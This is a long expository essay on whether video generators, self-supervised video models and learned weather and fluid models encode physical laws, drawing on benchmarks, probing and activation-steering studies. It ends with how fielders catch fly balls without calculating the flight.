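Some robot policies choose actions and also predict what will happen by generating video. Video generators only make the prediction. Given a picture of a ball in mid-air, a generator has to produce frames in which the ball falls, so researchers can measure how well it predicts the motion. They also look for physics inside these models by running them on videos with known physics and probing the activations. The two tests often give different results. Generators draw falling balls badly, but researchers can use probes to recover the strength of gravity from the activations of at least three of them.

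### Copying the nearest example

Most video generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a video remains. To save computation, they work on a compressed version of the video, called the latent, and a separate network converts it to and from pixels. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models from scratch to see whether they could learn the laws of motion from video alone. In the simulated training videos, a ball moved at a constant speed, two balls collided, or a ball launched sideways fell along a parabola. The models received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the velocity, and generated the rest.

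On new videos with sizes and speeds from the training range, the results were nearly perfect. For a ball moving at constant speed, a model with 310 million weights, trained on 3 million videos, had a velocity error of 0.012, compared with 0.010 when the true videos were measured the same way. The error was 0.427 when sizes or speeds fell outside the training range. More training data did not consistently reduce this error. A mid-sized model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 with 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos.

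Motion at constant speed is about the simplest there is. At any speed, the ball's next position is 2xₙ − xₙ₋₁, where xₙ is its present position and xₙ₋₁ the one before. A model that used this rule would handle new speeds, so these models had learned something narrower. In another experiment, the training videos contained only very slow and very fast balls. When the first frames showed a ball moving at medium speed, its speed in the generated video tended to drift towards one of those in the training data. When the researchers narrowed the gap between the slow and fast speeds, the models mostly got the missing speeds right, much as a curve fitted through a few points is accurate between them but unreliable beyond them.

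Kang and colleagues conclude that the models imitate the most similar training example, and they tested what counts as similar. For example, they trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then showed it a blue ball. The ball turned into a square right after the given frames, and the model matched colour rather than shape in all 1,400 tests of this kind. Comparing other pairs of attributes gave the order of priority as colour, size, velocity, shape. Velocity ranked third, although it is the only one of these attributes that affects where an object moving at constant speed goes next.

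This order shows an inductive bias, since the training videos didn't determine which attribute the models should rely on. If every small ball in training is slow, "small balls move slowly" fits the data as well as "balls keep their speed" does. The experiment also provides little evidence about gravity in particular, because gravity had the same strength in every video of a falling ball. The models therefore didn't need to represent it separately, just as a launcher on one planet doesn't.

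The models were better at combining familiar events. In a more complex simulation, each video showed four of eight kinds of object falling and hitting each other. People judged 67% of the models' videos of new combinations physically abnormal when the training data covered six combinations of objects, and 10% when it covered 60.

### Balls that fall too slowly

Larger generators trained on real footage have many more falling objects in their training data. In *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) measured gravity in videos from six of these generators. They gave each one a picture of a ball at a known height h, between half a metre and four metres, and timed its fall. If the fall takes t seconds, the effective gravity is 2h/t². The averages for the six models ranged from 1.51 to 2.27 metres per second squared, close to the Moon's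 1.62. Wan 5B averaged 1.81, which means a ball takes 1.49 seconds to fall two metres, compared with 0.64 seconds on Earth.

However, a perfectly Newtonian fall shown in slow motion would also give a low figure, because playing a clip at half speed doubles every time and divides every acceleration by four. Thozhiyoor and colleagues therefore worked out how much too slow each model was on 30 clips and sped up 45 others by the same factor. The average accelerations then came out between about 9 and 14, but individual clips still varied enormously. That variation doesn't settle whether the falls are Newtonian either, because each clip might be slowed by a different amount.

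A test with two balls avoids the problem because both balls appear in the same clip. Two identical balls drop at the same moment from different heights, and they should cover equal distances in equal times whatever the strength of gravity or the playback speed. The researchers timed how long the upper ball took to fall the distance the lower ball fell before landing, and compared that with the lower ball's time. The last column of the table gives the average difference in frames, at 24 frames per second, with positive numbers where the upper ball was slower.

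| Generator | Average effective gravity (m/s²) | Range after correcting the speed (m/s²) | Lag of the upper ball (frames) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | 2.27 | 1.3 to 29 | +6.7 |
| Wan 14B | 2.18 | 1.8 to 321 | +2.2 |
| Cosmos 2B | 1.85 | 1.4 to 70 | −2.8 |
| Wan 5B | 1.81 | 1.8 to 49 | −4.2 |
| Cosmos 14B | 1.51 | 1.8 to 76 | +4.0 |
| Wan 5B with added training | 6.43 | 2.4 to 27 | −1.0 |

In Veo 3's videos, the upper ball took over a quarter of a second longer on average. Uniform slow motion can't produce this, so at least part of the error is in the motion itself. Thozhiyoor and colleagues also argue that larger models do worse, but their evidence is two pairs of models, and in one of them (Wan) the larger model's average gravity was slightly higher.

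The last row is for Wan 5B with a small set of extra weights trained on 100 clips of single falling balls. Its effective gravity rose to about two thirds of the Earth's. It also improved on scenes with two balls and on cubes sliding down slopes, which the extra training didn't include. Thozhiyoor and colleagues suggest that Wan already contained the relevant physics but relied on it too little. The improvement with two balls is weak support for this, because the models in Kang's experiments could also combine motions they had seen only separately. The slopes are a better test, but only 12 clips showed them. *What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) shows one way to make the test stricter. It trains generators with rewards based on Newton's laws, then tests them on ranges of speeds and slopes left out of training.

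### Scores in late 2026

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2026) presents Physics-IQ, a widely used benchmark from 2025 that scores a generated video by its similarity to footage of what really happened. According to *SPAR* (2026), a revised version called Physics-IQ Verified averages four measures of similarity over 160 inputs that involve forces, light, heat and the properties of materials. This kind of score is hard to interpret as a test of whether a model follows physical laws, because a video loses points if a ball falls exactly as it should but starts a few frames late.

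*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) measures physical relationships instead. Its benchmark has 40 tasks, and the paper reports results for eight generators, none from Google or OpenAI. For a ball thrown at 45°, the maximum height should be a quarter of the range. Both lengths are proportional to v²/g, so the ratio doesn't depend on launch speed, gravity or the scale of the picture. For a dropped ball, the distance fallen should grow with the square of the time. A video of a ball on the Moon or in uniform slow motion would pass both tests.

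The best generator, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, scored 57.76 out of 100 overall. All eight generators scored above 93 on a task where water settles to the same level in connected vessels, but they averaged 26.61 on free fall. Even that average overstates their physics, because each score is 15% visual consistency and 85% physics. All the free-fall videos passed the consistency check, which gave them between 12 and 15 points, so the physics part must have averaged only about 14 to 17 out of 100. Any constant acceleration would have scored well, so the generated balls weren't just falling under weak gravity.

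These scores depend on how strictly the benchmark penalises errors, so 57.76 doesn't mean that 58% of the physics was right. The measurements seem sound, since animations that followed the correct equations scored 97.53 on average, but clean animations are probably easier to measure than generated footage.

Other recent benchmarks show that high visual quality doesn't guarantee accurate physics. *PVBench* (2026) also ranks Seedance 2.5 first, but gives it much lower scores for physics than for visual quality and following the prompt. In *Principia* (2026), six generators scored about 0.8 for visual quality but under 0.5 for physics, even after the researchers discarded videos in which, for example, a dropped object didn't move down.

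*Motion Without State* (2026) offers a more specific diagnosis. It changes only the shape of the track that a ball rolls along, keeping the starting point and the physical law the same. Without friction losses, a real ball's speed depends on the total height it has lost, so it carries the speed from a steep stretch onto a level one. In videos from nine models, the slope changed the ball's speed locally, but the effect didn't build up along the track. Inputs that applied to the whole clip set the ball's destination and overall pace. Uniform slow motion doesn't explain this, since a slowed-down Newtonian ball would still gather speed. The ball's state consists of its position and velocity, and if this diagnosis is right, these models don't carry the velocity forward from frame to frame as a simulator does.

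The physics may also come from the prompt. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that an apple may fall only because the prompt described it falling. A stricter test would leave the outcome out of the prompt and make it depend on a small detail of the scene, which is the idea behind *The Flip Test* (2026). Moving a cup near the edge of a table by a few millimetres can determine whether it falls, so a model that tracks the state of the world should generate a different future after such a move. According to the paper's full title, video world models fail to learn this state. Kang and colleagues had seen a similar problem when a ball was almost exactly as wide as a gap, but they attributed it to the images, in which the difference was about a pixel.

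### Surprise at impossible events

A model can be good at predicting what happens in a video without being good at generating video. V-JEPA, a model from Meta, doesn't generate video at all. It learns by predicting the activations that hidden parts of a video would produce, rather than their pixels. Researchers have tested it by adapting violation of expectation, a method developmental psychologists use to study what babies expect. The psychologists show babies impossible events, such as a toy vanishing behind a screen, and check whether they look for longer. For V-JEPA, researchers measure surprise as the distance between the predicted activations and the actual ones.

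*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) tested V-JEPA on pairs of videos, one physically possible and one impossible. The model's prediction error was higher for the impossible video in 98% of pairs in the IntPhys benchmark and 62% in InfLevel, where guessing would give 50%. Untrained copies of the network stayed near chance, so the effect came from training. A model trained on only one week of video still did significantly better than chance. Models that predict pixels did much worse.

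This is more direct evidence of a predictor than a probe can give, because nobody fitted anything to the labels "possible" and "impossible". But the impossible events in IntPhys are objects that vanish, change shape or jump from place to place. A model could have high prediction error on all of these without representing how fast things fall. A test for gravity would need pairs of videos that show the same ball falling at different rates, with something else in the scene to indicate the playback speed. The neuroscientist Karl Friston objected in Quanta Magazine (2025) that V-JEPA doesn't represent how uncertain its predictions are. Matched pairs reduce this problem, since both videos are about equally hard to predict up to the impossible event.

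*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) probed models of this type layer by layer. Physical information became readable quite suddenly about a third of the way through the network, was clearest in the middle layers and faded towards the output. The directions in the activations that encode which way an object is moving were almost at right angles to those that separate possible from impossible events. A physics engine would use the same velocity for both, but these models apparently don't, or at least not in a form that linear methods can detect. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) changes such representations in a related model, VideoMAE, while it runs.

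Video shows motion more directly than it shows forces. In *NewtPhys*, Cavada, Paul and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of scenes labelled with forces, velocities and collisions, and tested 56 models that answer questions about images. The models did reasonably well on common-sense questions but struggled with Newtonian physics. Because the models answer in words, their failures don't show whether forces can be read from their activations.

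### Reading physics from a video generator

Video generators normally make their own videos, which come without the labels needed to train a probe. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, therefore took real and simulated clips from IntPhys and InfLevel and ran the generators' denoising process backwards, from the finished clip to noise. They recorded the activations along the way and trained linear probes to tell physically possible clips from impossible ones. The probes were right 81.27% of the time for a small version of Wan, compared with 71.36% for V-JEPA 2, a later version of V-JEPA.

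V-JEPA's 98% came from an easier test, which was to pick the impossible video from a matched pair. Here the probe classified each clip alone, and the percentages are averages over all layers and both benchmarks.

Esmati and colleagues found that a probe on the latent, before the generator had processed it, did no better than chance, and concluded that the generator constructs the physical signal itself. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* disputes this. The generator computes its activations from the latent, the prompt and random noise, so the activations can't contain more information about the clip than those inputs do. The probe failed partly because it read an average of the latent over the whole clip, which hardly changes when a ball vanishes for a moment. Linear probes that kept the frames in order also did little better than chance, because they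 couldn't compute the size of a change regardless of its direction. When the paper gave a linear probe the size of the change in each part of the picture from one frame to the next, the probe picked the impossible video in 78% of IntPhys pairs.

That probe still scored only about 62% on single clips, so the generator probably makes the signal easier to read. This processing is useful, but it doesn't add information that was missing from the input.

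The same paper tests whether generators "know more than they show", a phrase from the subtitle of Esmati's paper. It uses models that generate human movement as joint positions in metres, at 20 frames per second. At each denoising step, such a model has an estimate of the finished movement, and the question is whether its layers contain information that this estimate lacks. The layers' activations added practically nothing to predictions of balance or of whether the body was off the ground. They did help predict how fast a jumping body would fall. A fifth of the way through denoising, adding a layer's activations to the estimate raised the R² from 0.35 to 0.43, but by three fifths of the way the gain had almost disappeared.

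One of these models, MDM, also generated jumps with a median acceleration of about 9.6 metres per second squared on simple jumping prompts. Because its output has fixed distance and time scales, this result suggests that slow-motion footage and unknown distances account for some of video generators' trouble with gravity. But MDM learned from a much narrower range of movements, and it sometimes left a walking body floating above the floor.

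In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) tested whether video generators represent gravity. They simulated 200 clips of a thrown ball, added noise and fed the clips to three generators. They then used linear probes to predict the strength of gravity and the launch angle from the activations around the ball. Even with the least noise, the R² was between 0.40 and 0.69 higher than for a probe on the input. The probes also worked, to some extent, with different backgrounds, camera angles and object shapes. A single frame doesn't reveal acceleration, so this is good evidence that the generators combine several frames into something close to it.

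### A readable signal and a badly drawn fall

CogVideoX-1.5, one of the three generators, had the lowest score for free fall in Gao's October 2026 test. It scored 18 out of 100, and most of those points were for visual consistency. Yet probes can read gravity from the model's activations.

The simplest explanation is that the two tests give the model different tasks. Kneifl and colleagues gave it clips of a ball already falling, so it only had to measure the fall. In Gao's test, the model started from a still picture and had to generate the fall itself. A person can easily notice that a ball in a film is falling too slowly and still draw a poor flip book of a falling ball. If this explanation is right, the probe has found a measurement of part of the scene, but the model may have no matching rule for generating motion.

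The generator may also have the right value for gravity during generation but not use it, as the pendulum network failed to use energy. A result from Esmati and colleagues is consistent with this. They added noise to one layer at a time during generation and used their probes to judge the resulting videos. The layers where noise did the most damage were mostly early, while plausibility was easiest to read from the middle layers. But noise disrupts everything a layer carries, so this doesn't show which information mattered.

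To decide between these explanations, researchers could run a gravity probe while the model generates a video of a falling ball, then compare the reading with the ball's acceleration in the video. Suppose the ball accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. If the probe also reads 2, either the model has the wrong value for gravity or its activations only reflect the motion in the unfinished video. If the probe reads 9.8, the right value is present in the activations but is lost before the video is finished. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* proposes an experiment of this kind as the next step, with the model's unfinished video as the baseline. The baseline is needed because an accurate probe reading might only reflect what that video already shows.

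The probe alone couldn't show whether the model uses the value, so the researchers would also have to change the value in the activations. Kneifl and colleagues did this for the direction a ball rolls. When they added the probe's vector to the activations, the ball in the generated video rolled the other way. For gravity, a good test scene would contain a falling ball and a swinging pendulum. A ball takes √(2l/g) seconds to fall a distance l, and a pendulum of length l takes about 2π√(l/g) seconds per swing, so the fall should last 0.225 of a swing whatever the gravity or playback speed. An edit that doubles gravity should make both motions 1.41 times as fast and leave this ratio unchanged. If only the ball speeds up, the edit has changed something about the ball, and the model has no single value of gravity that governs the whole scene.

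## Weather and fluid models: testing deployed systems with situations that never occurred

Learned weather models produce forecasts good enough for forecasting centres to use, so their errors are harder to spot than a ball falling too slowly in a generated video. To find out what these models have learned, researchers have tested them on atmospheres that never existed, for which theory or a physics-based model gives the expected result.

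### Forecasts without equations of motion

A conventional weather model solves the equations for moving air, heat and moisture in steps of seconds or minutes. A learned forecaster replaces the solver with a neural network N that jumps several hours at once:

x(t + Δt) = N(x(t)).

Here x is the state of the atmosphere. For Pangu-Weather, a much-studied model from 2023, x contains 69 numbers for every point on a global grid with a spacing of a quarter of a degree, or about 72 million numbers. They give the temperature, humidity, wind and height of the air at 13 pressure levels, and the conditions at the surface. Pangu-Weather consists of four networks that forecast 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead in a single step. A 32-hour forecast takes one 24-hour step, one 6-hour step and two 1-hour steps.

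Training compares each prediction with the weather that followed in ERA5, a record of past weather. Pangu was trained on data from 1979 to 2017. Its training included no equations of motion, but such equations shaped the data, because ERA5 comes from a physics-based model repeatedly corrected with observations.

The networks can't be forecasting simply by looking up similar weather in past records. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that finding close enough matches would take about 10³⁰ years of records, and the networks had about 40. But a network could still match patterns region by region and blend them, which would be very different from encoding how air moves.

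### Disturbing an average atmosphere

To separate these possibilities, Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, used Pangu as a laboratory. They began with the average atmosphere x̄ for a season, which is smoother than the weather on any real day. After each step they subtracted the change that Pangu makes to this average:

x(t + 1) = N(x(t)) − (N(x̄) − x̄) + f.

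Without a disturbance, the average atmosphere then stays exactly as it is. The researchers could disturb it at the start, or use f to add something, such as heat, at every step. The effects of a local disturbance spread outwards from the source, as they do in the real atmosphere. The researchers had expected the effects to reach the whole globe immediately, since nothing in the training prevented that.

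In the most telling of their four experiments, Hakim and Masanam lowered the 500 hPa surface, the height at which the pressure is about half that at sea level, by up to 100 metres over part of the North Pacific, but left the wind unchanged. Outside the deep tropics, wind normally blows around such a low, so this state was badly out of balance. In theory, air should start to flow into the low, and the Earth's rotation should then turn it to the right until it circles the low.

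Pangu predicted this sequence. After one hour, the added wind blew towards the low at about 5 metres per second. After three hours it had reached about 10 metres per second and turned clockwise, and after six hours it blew almost parallel to the contours of the low. The low, initially 100 metres deep, had filled to 89, 74 and 58 metres at those times. When the researchers put the low on the equator, where the turning effect of the Earth's rotation vanishes, the air flowed straight towards the centre and turned more slowly.

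The other experiments also gave realistic results:

- Weak heating of the tropics, by 0.1°C a day, set off a train of waves that reached the middle latitudes and grew for 20 days.
- A disturbance on the winter jet stream over the Pacific developed into storms with fronts. The same experiment in summer conditions produced much weaker storms.
- Small areas of low pressure in the subtropical Atlantic grew into hurricanes only if they started out more than about 5 hPa deep. When the researchers removed all the water vapour, a low that had grown rapidly before now decayed.

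The hurricane result is weaker evidence than the wind result. Lows in dry air presumably seldom grow in the training data either, so a learned association between moisture and growth could explain it. The wind result is much harder to explain as copying from past weather, because the test started with a deep low that had no wind around it. It is therefore good evidence that Pangu contains a model of the dynamics that still works for states unlike those in training. The evidence is qualitative, though. Hakim and Masanam chose the tests themselves and compared the results with theory and earlier studies, but did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model.

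### Errors that don't grow fast enough

Pangu did much worse in a comparison with a physics-based model. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, started forecasts from almost identical atmospheres and measured how quickly they diverged. If errors doubled every day whatever their size, halving the initial error would always add another day of useful forecast, and there would be no limit to how far ahead anyone could predict. In physics-based models, tiny errors grow far faster than that because storm clouds amplify them, so better measurements extend the forecast by less and less. Meteorologists call the resulting limit on prediction the butterfly effect.

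The key test compared forecasts whose starting conditions differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere. In ICON, a physics-based model with a grid fine enough to simulate storm clouds, the variance of the wind between forecasts grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. In Pangu, the differences grew slowly from the start. The two models roughly agreed when the initial differences were of the usual size.

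*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) repeated the test with six learned models, including Pangu. None reproduced the effect consistently. Pangu and Aurora, a much larger model, showed no fast growth. GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM showed some, but it came from numerical noise and was unrelated to rain. FourCastNet and NeuralGCM showed none when the researchers ran them on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip. The tests of early growth covered the whole globe, but all of them started from a single date in June 2021.

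Selz and Craig suspect that the training data explain the missing butterfly effect, because the models have little else in common. Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested a more specific explanation, that the data leave out small, fast processes. They used the Lorenz 96 system, a set of equations in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables forecast them well but had no butterfly effect. Networks of the same design trained on all the variables, at the finest time step, showed rapid error growth much like the real system's, but their forecasts were about seven times worse.

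Pangu shows a similar trade-off. Its 24-hour network makes useful forecasts for 9.3 days. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues used only the 1-hour network, small errors grew much faster, but the forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. This result alone is ambiguous, because the 1-hour network also runs 24 times as often for each day of forecast, and each run can add new errors. The Lorenz experiments give clearer evidence, because networks without the fast variables mostly kept their slow error growth even at the finest time step.

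Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict the past. The equations of the atmosphere can't in practice be run backwards, because friction and mixing destroy information and tiny errors grow rapidly when a solver tries to reverse these processes. But a network trained on ERA5 made useful predictions up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. The researchers argue that the networks learn the behaviour of a smoother atmosphere, which includes the average effect of small processes but not the processes themselves. The result might also suggest that the network learned the weather as one learns a video, which can be played in either direction, but the researchers reject this reading, partly because of tests like Hakim and Masanam's.

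This seems to explain both sets of results best. Pangu can respond correctly to a deep low because the large-scale flow governs that response, and still get the growth of tiny errors wrong because its data lack the clouds that amplify them. Whether it has the dynamics of the atmosphere therefore depends on which variables count as the state. It has a good approximate rule for large-scale weather, which differs from the rule a solver would give for the air itself.

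*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models that produce many possible forecasts at once, again from one starting date. Three of them had a related gap. In the atmosphere, small eddies pass energy on to larger ones, but GenCast, AIFS-ENS and FourCastNet 3 didn't show this transfer, even though they had realistic amounts of energy at each scale. The ensemble version of NeuralGCM showed it, and is the only one of the four that solves physical equations for the large-scale flow.

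This probably matters little for everyday forecasting. Current measurements of the atmosphere are so imprecise that ordinary, slower-growing errors dominate from the start, and Selz and Craig found that all the models handle those errors reasonably well.

### Removing the strongest cyclones

Extreme storms matter to forecasters, and they also test whether a rule learned by a model extends beyond its training examples. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained FourCastNet on ERA5 data from which they had removed every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa. Stronger cyclones have lower central pressure, so this removed nearly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones, along with a quarter of the data. They then had the model forecast 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, in which the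 pressure fell below 970 hPa.

They also trained FourCastNet on the full data, on data with a random quarter removed but all the strong cyclones kept, and on two datasets that each left out the strong cyclones of only one ocean, the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. They trained five networks on each of the five datasets, 25 in all. Every network forecast each cyclone from 51 slightly different starting states.

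The networks trained without strong cyclones couldn't forecast one. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all the forecasts from networks trained on the full data predicted pressures below 970 hPa, while those from networks trained without strong cyclones stayed above 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a cyclone stronger than any in their training data, these networks predicted that it would weaken. Networks trained with a random quarter of the data removed did as well as those trained on all of it, so the failure didn't come from having less data.

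When trained without strong cyclones, FourCastNet forecast a Category 5 hurricane as a Category 3, but ordinary measures of accuracy did not reveal this weakness. On global weather, weak cyclones and even the paths of strong cyclones, the model was about as accurate as the version trained on all the data.

The failure resembles that of a curve fitted to throws between 2 and 8 metres, which goes wrong at 10. A solver doesn't have this limit, because it applies the same equations to weak and strong cyclones. The training data still contained winter storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but those storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat released by condensing water vapour. FourCastNet evidently didn't learn a rule common to both kinds of storm that it could extend to a strong tropical cyclone.

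However, networks trained on strong cyclones from every ocean but one did much better on strong cyclones in the missing ocean than networks trained on none. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific cyclones, they did about as well as the networks trained on all the data. What FourCastNet learns about strong cyclones in some oceans therefore carries over to others, though it apparently doesn't extend to cyclones stronger than those in its training data.

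Sun and colleagues also checked a physical relation that holds in cyclones above the lowest layer of air:

g ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + fv.

Z is the height of a pressure surface, r the distance from the storm's centre, v the wind speed around it, and f a number that depends on latitude and the Earth's rotation. If the wind blows at 50 metres per second 50 kilometres from the centre of a hurricane at 28° north, the pressure surface must rise by 5.4 metres for each kilometre outwards. At 55 metres per second, it must rise by 6.6 metres. ERA5 satisfies this relation, but FourCastNet's forecasts did not within about 200 kilometres of the centre, even when the model was trained on the full data. So a network can forecast a cyclone's strength fairly well without keeping its wind and pressure consistent.

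Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet, an early model, partly because it takes little compute to train. They tested only one kind of extreme weather, but they expect newer models to share the problem because those learn in much the same way. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (October 2026) evaluated three recent models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use outperformed a leading physics-based system by a wider margin near cyclones than globally. However, nobody had kept strong cyclones out of their training, so this result doesn't show whether the models can extrapolate. Testing that would require retraining them without such storms.

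AI weather models can also be less accurate when a cyclone takes an unusual path. According to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), Pangu predicted the tracks of cyclones from 2020 to 2024 better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on rare sudden turns such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

Another way to get an unseen storm is to search for a starting state that leads to one. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) slightly changed the weather before Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In their model, the storm instead took a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which turned west into the United States in 2012, and its pressure fell more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. Such a storm may be physically possible, but there is no real storm to compare it with, so the result can't show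 that the model got its strength right.

### Turning a hurricane up and down

All these tests examine only the model's inputs and outputs. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) examined the internal activations of GraphCast, which represents the globe by 40,962 nodes with 512 activations each. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each node's activations as a sum of at most 32 directions from a dictionary of 4,096. The autoencoder learns these directions, called features, without labels, so the researchers have to work out afterwards what each one responds to.

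One feature tracked tropical cyclones around the world. It detected them with an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single unit. A score of 1 would mean it found every cyclone without false alarms. Two other features tracked the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which isn't among GraphCast's inputs or outputs. The network may have inferred the ice from its effects on the air, but MacMillan and Ouellette point out that they have shown only a correlation. Anything that follows the seasons near the poles would match the ice to some extent, and even an untrained copy of GraphCast had features with yearly cycles.

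For the cyclone feature they went further and intervened on a forecast of Hurricane Ida:

1. They gave GraphCast the weather of 28 August 2021, when Ida was about to intensify rapidly, and ran it as far as the eighth of its 16 processing layers.
2. At each node, they measured the strength α of the cyclone feature.
3. They changed the node's activations h to h + γαw, where w is the feature's direction. With γ = 0.1, for example, the feature becomes 10% stronger and everything else stays the same.
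4. They let the remaining layers run, which gave a forecast for six hours later.
5. They fed this forecast back into GraphCast and made the same change again, for 40 steps or ten days.

Strengthening the feature made the hurricane stronger, with faster winds and lower pressure, and weakening the feature did the opposite. Ida kept roughly the same path and still died out over land. Only the largest increase, γ = 0.5, produced a runaway storm that made no physical sense. With moderate changes, wind and pressure still followed the relation that FourCastNet had broken, so the edit didn't simply scale up one of them.

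GraphCast therefore uses this feature in its forecasts. The feature represents part of the state: whether a cyclone is present and how strong it is. The experiment provides less evidence about the rule by which cyclones develop, because the researchers reapplied the edit at every step. It is unclear where the balance between wind and pressure comes from. The feature may encode both together, or later layers may correct an unbalanced storm, as MacMillan and Ouellette suggest. GraphCast's training data also included many strong cyclones, so a moderate edit may just make Ida more like the storms in that data.

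The method itself could obscure which mechanisms a model represents. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) argues that ordinary sparse autoencoders can merge several physical mechanisms into one feature, and it replaces their fixed response with curves learned for each feature.

### Adding a vortex to a smooth flow

Walrus is a transformer trained on simulations of many physical systems, from fluids to exploding stars. In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction in its activations that represents a vortex. They ran Walrus on flows in which two layers of fluid slide past each other, some with vortices and some smooth. They averaged the activations of its last processing block for each group and took the difference between the averages as the vortex direction.

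When they subtracted this direction during a prediction, the vortices disappeared. That alone proves little, because Walrus predicts changes from one moment to the next, so an edit that suppressed all change would also leave the flow smooth. But adding the direction to a smooth flow created vortices, which is much harder to explain that way. Directions found in the same way increased or decreased mixing and made events happen earlier or later.

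Fear and colleagues then averaged the vortex direction over space, to remove information about where the original vortices had been, and added it to predictions for other systems. Rotation increased in a simulation of colliding gases, especially along shock fronts, where real vortices tend to form. Moving spots turned into spirals in a simulation of two reacting chemicals, which has no flowing fluid.

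Fear and colleagues take this as a sign that Walrus has an abstract representation of rotation. The chemical result could equally mean that the direction represents a shape rather than physics, since a chemical spiral and a fluid vortex look alike but have different causes. The edit comes just before Walrus turns its activations back into a picture of the flow, so it might also change the appearance of the result more than the underlying physics, as the researchers themselves note. They judged the results largely by eye, and some looked wrong. For example, subtracting the original, unaveraged direction from a smooth flow turned the pattern of high and low pressure upside down instead of flattening it.

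One observation does suggest that Walrus's own dynamics play a part. A flow that was already close to forming vortices needed only a small push, and its pressure and velocity remained plausible. Flows further from that point needed stronger pushes, which eventually distorted the other quantities badly. If the direction simply added vortices to the output, it is unclear why the push required would depend on how close the fluid was to forming them by itself.

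## People and animals that catch and aim

People and animals hit moving targets without studying mechanics, and researchers have argued since the 1960s about whether they need a model of gravity to do it. The standard case is a cricket or baseball fielder running to catch a high ball. *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball* (McLeod and Dienes, 1996) describes three balls that approach a fielder from 45 metres away, all launched at 45° but at slightly different speeds. One will land 5 metres in front of him, one will reach him and one will land 5 metres behind him. After 0.84 seconds the balls' paths have hardly separated, but most competent fielders are already running.

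*Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* attributes to Saxberg the view that a fielder perceives the ball's initial speed, direction and angle, simulates its flight internally, and goes to the predicted landing place. McLeod and Dienes doubt that anybody can see those quantities accurately enough. Air resistance also makes the calculation harder, since it can shorten the flight of a well-hit baseball by up to 40%.

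### Catching without calculating the flight

In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman showed that a fielder could use a much simpler rule. Suppose the ball approaches at a horizontal speed u and lands after T seconds. Without air resistance, its height after t seconds is

y = ½gt(T − t).

A fielder who stands at the landing point is a horizontal distance x = u(T − t) from the ball. If α is the angle at which he looks up at it, then

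tan α = y/x = gt/(2u).

The factor T − t cancels, so tan α rises at a constant rate. If a ball travels 45 metres in 3 seconds, tan α for a fielder at the landing point is 0.33 after one second and 0.65 after two. For a fielder 5 metres too far back, it is 0.28 and then 0.49, so the rise is slowing and he should run forward. For one 5 metres too close, it is 0.39 and then 0.98, so the rise is speeding up and he should run back. If he runs at the constant speed that gets him to the landing point when the ball does, x is still proportional to T − t, so tan α again rises at a constant rate.

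The rate, g/(2u), depends on gravity, but the fielder only has to keep it constant and doesn't need to know its value. On the Moon, a ball hit the same way would stay up for 18 seconds and tan α would rise a sixth as fast, but the rule would still work. IBM Research's *Ponder This January 2000* (2000) sets the problem on an airless planet without specifying its gravity, and the solution is the same.

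Chapman's derivation assumes constant gravity and no air resistance, so the ball follows a parabola. McLeod and Dienes show that the rule needs neither assumption if the fielder can vary his speed. The ball's distance from him is always x = y/tan α, where y is its height. If he runs so that tan α keeps rising steadily at its initial rate, tan α is still positive and finite at the end of the flight, so the ball's distance from him reaches zero when its height does. This works only if the ball is moving towards him and he is fast enough.

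A fielder who keeps the angle itself constant, as in the version Gigerenzer and Brighton describe, would also catch the ball in principle. But while it is still rising, this strategy can make him run backwards even if the ball will land in front of him.

McLeod and Dienes filmed six skilled catchers as a machine fired about 50 balls at each, landing up to 10 metres in front of or behind them. Until about a quarter of a second before the catch, the fielders kept tan α rising at a nearly constant rate. They were nearly always still running when they caught the ball. When a higher ball took 4 seconds to come down instead of 3, a fielder covering the same distance ran more slowly and again arrived just in time. A fielder who knew where the ball would land would probably have gone there and waited.

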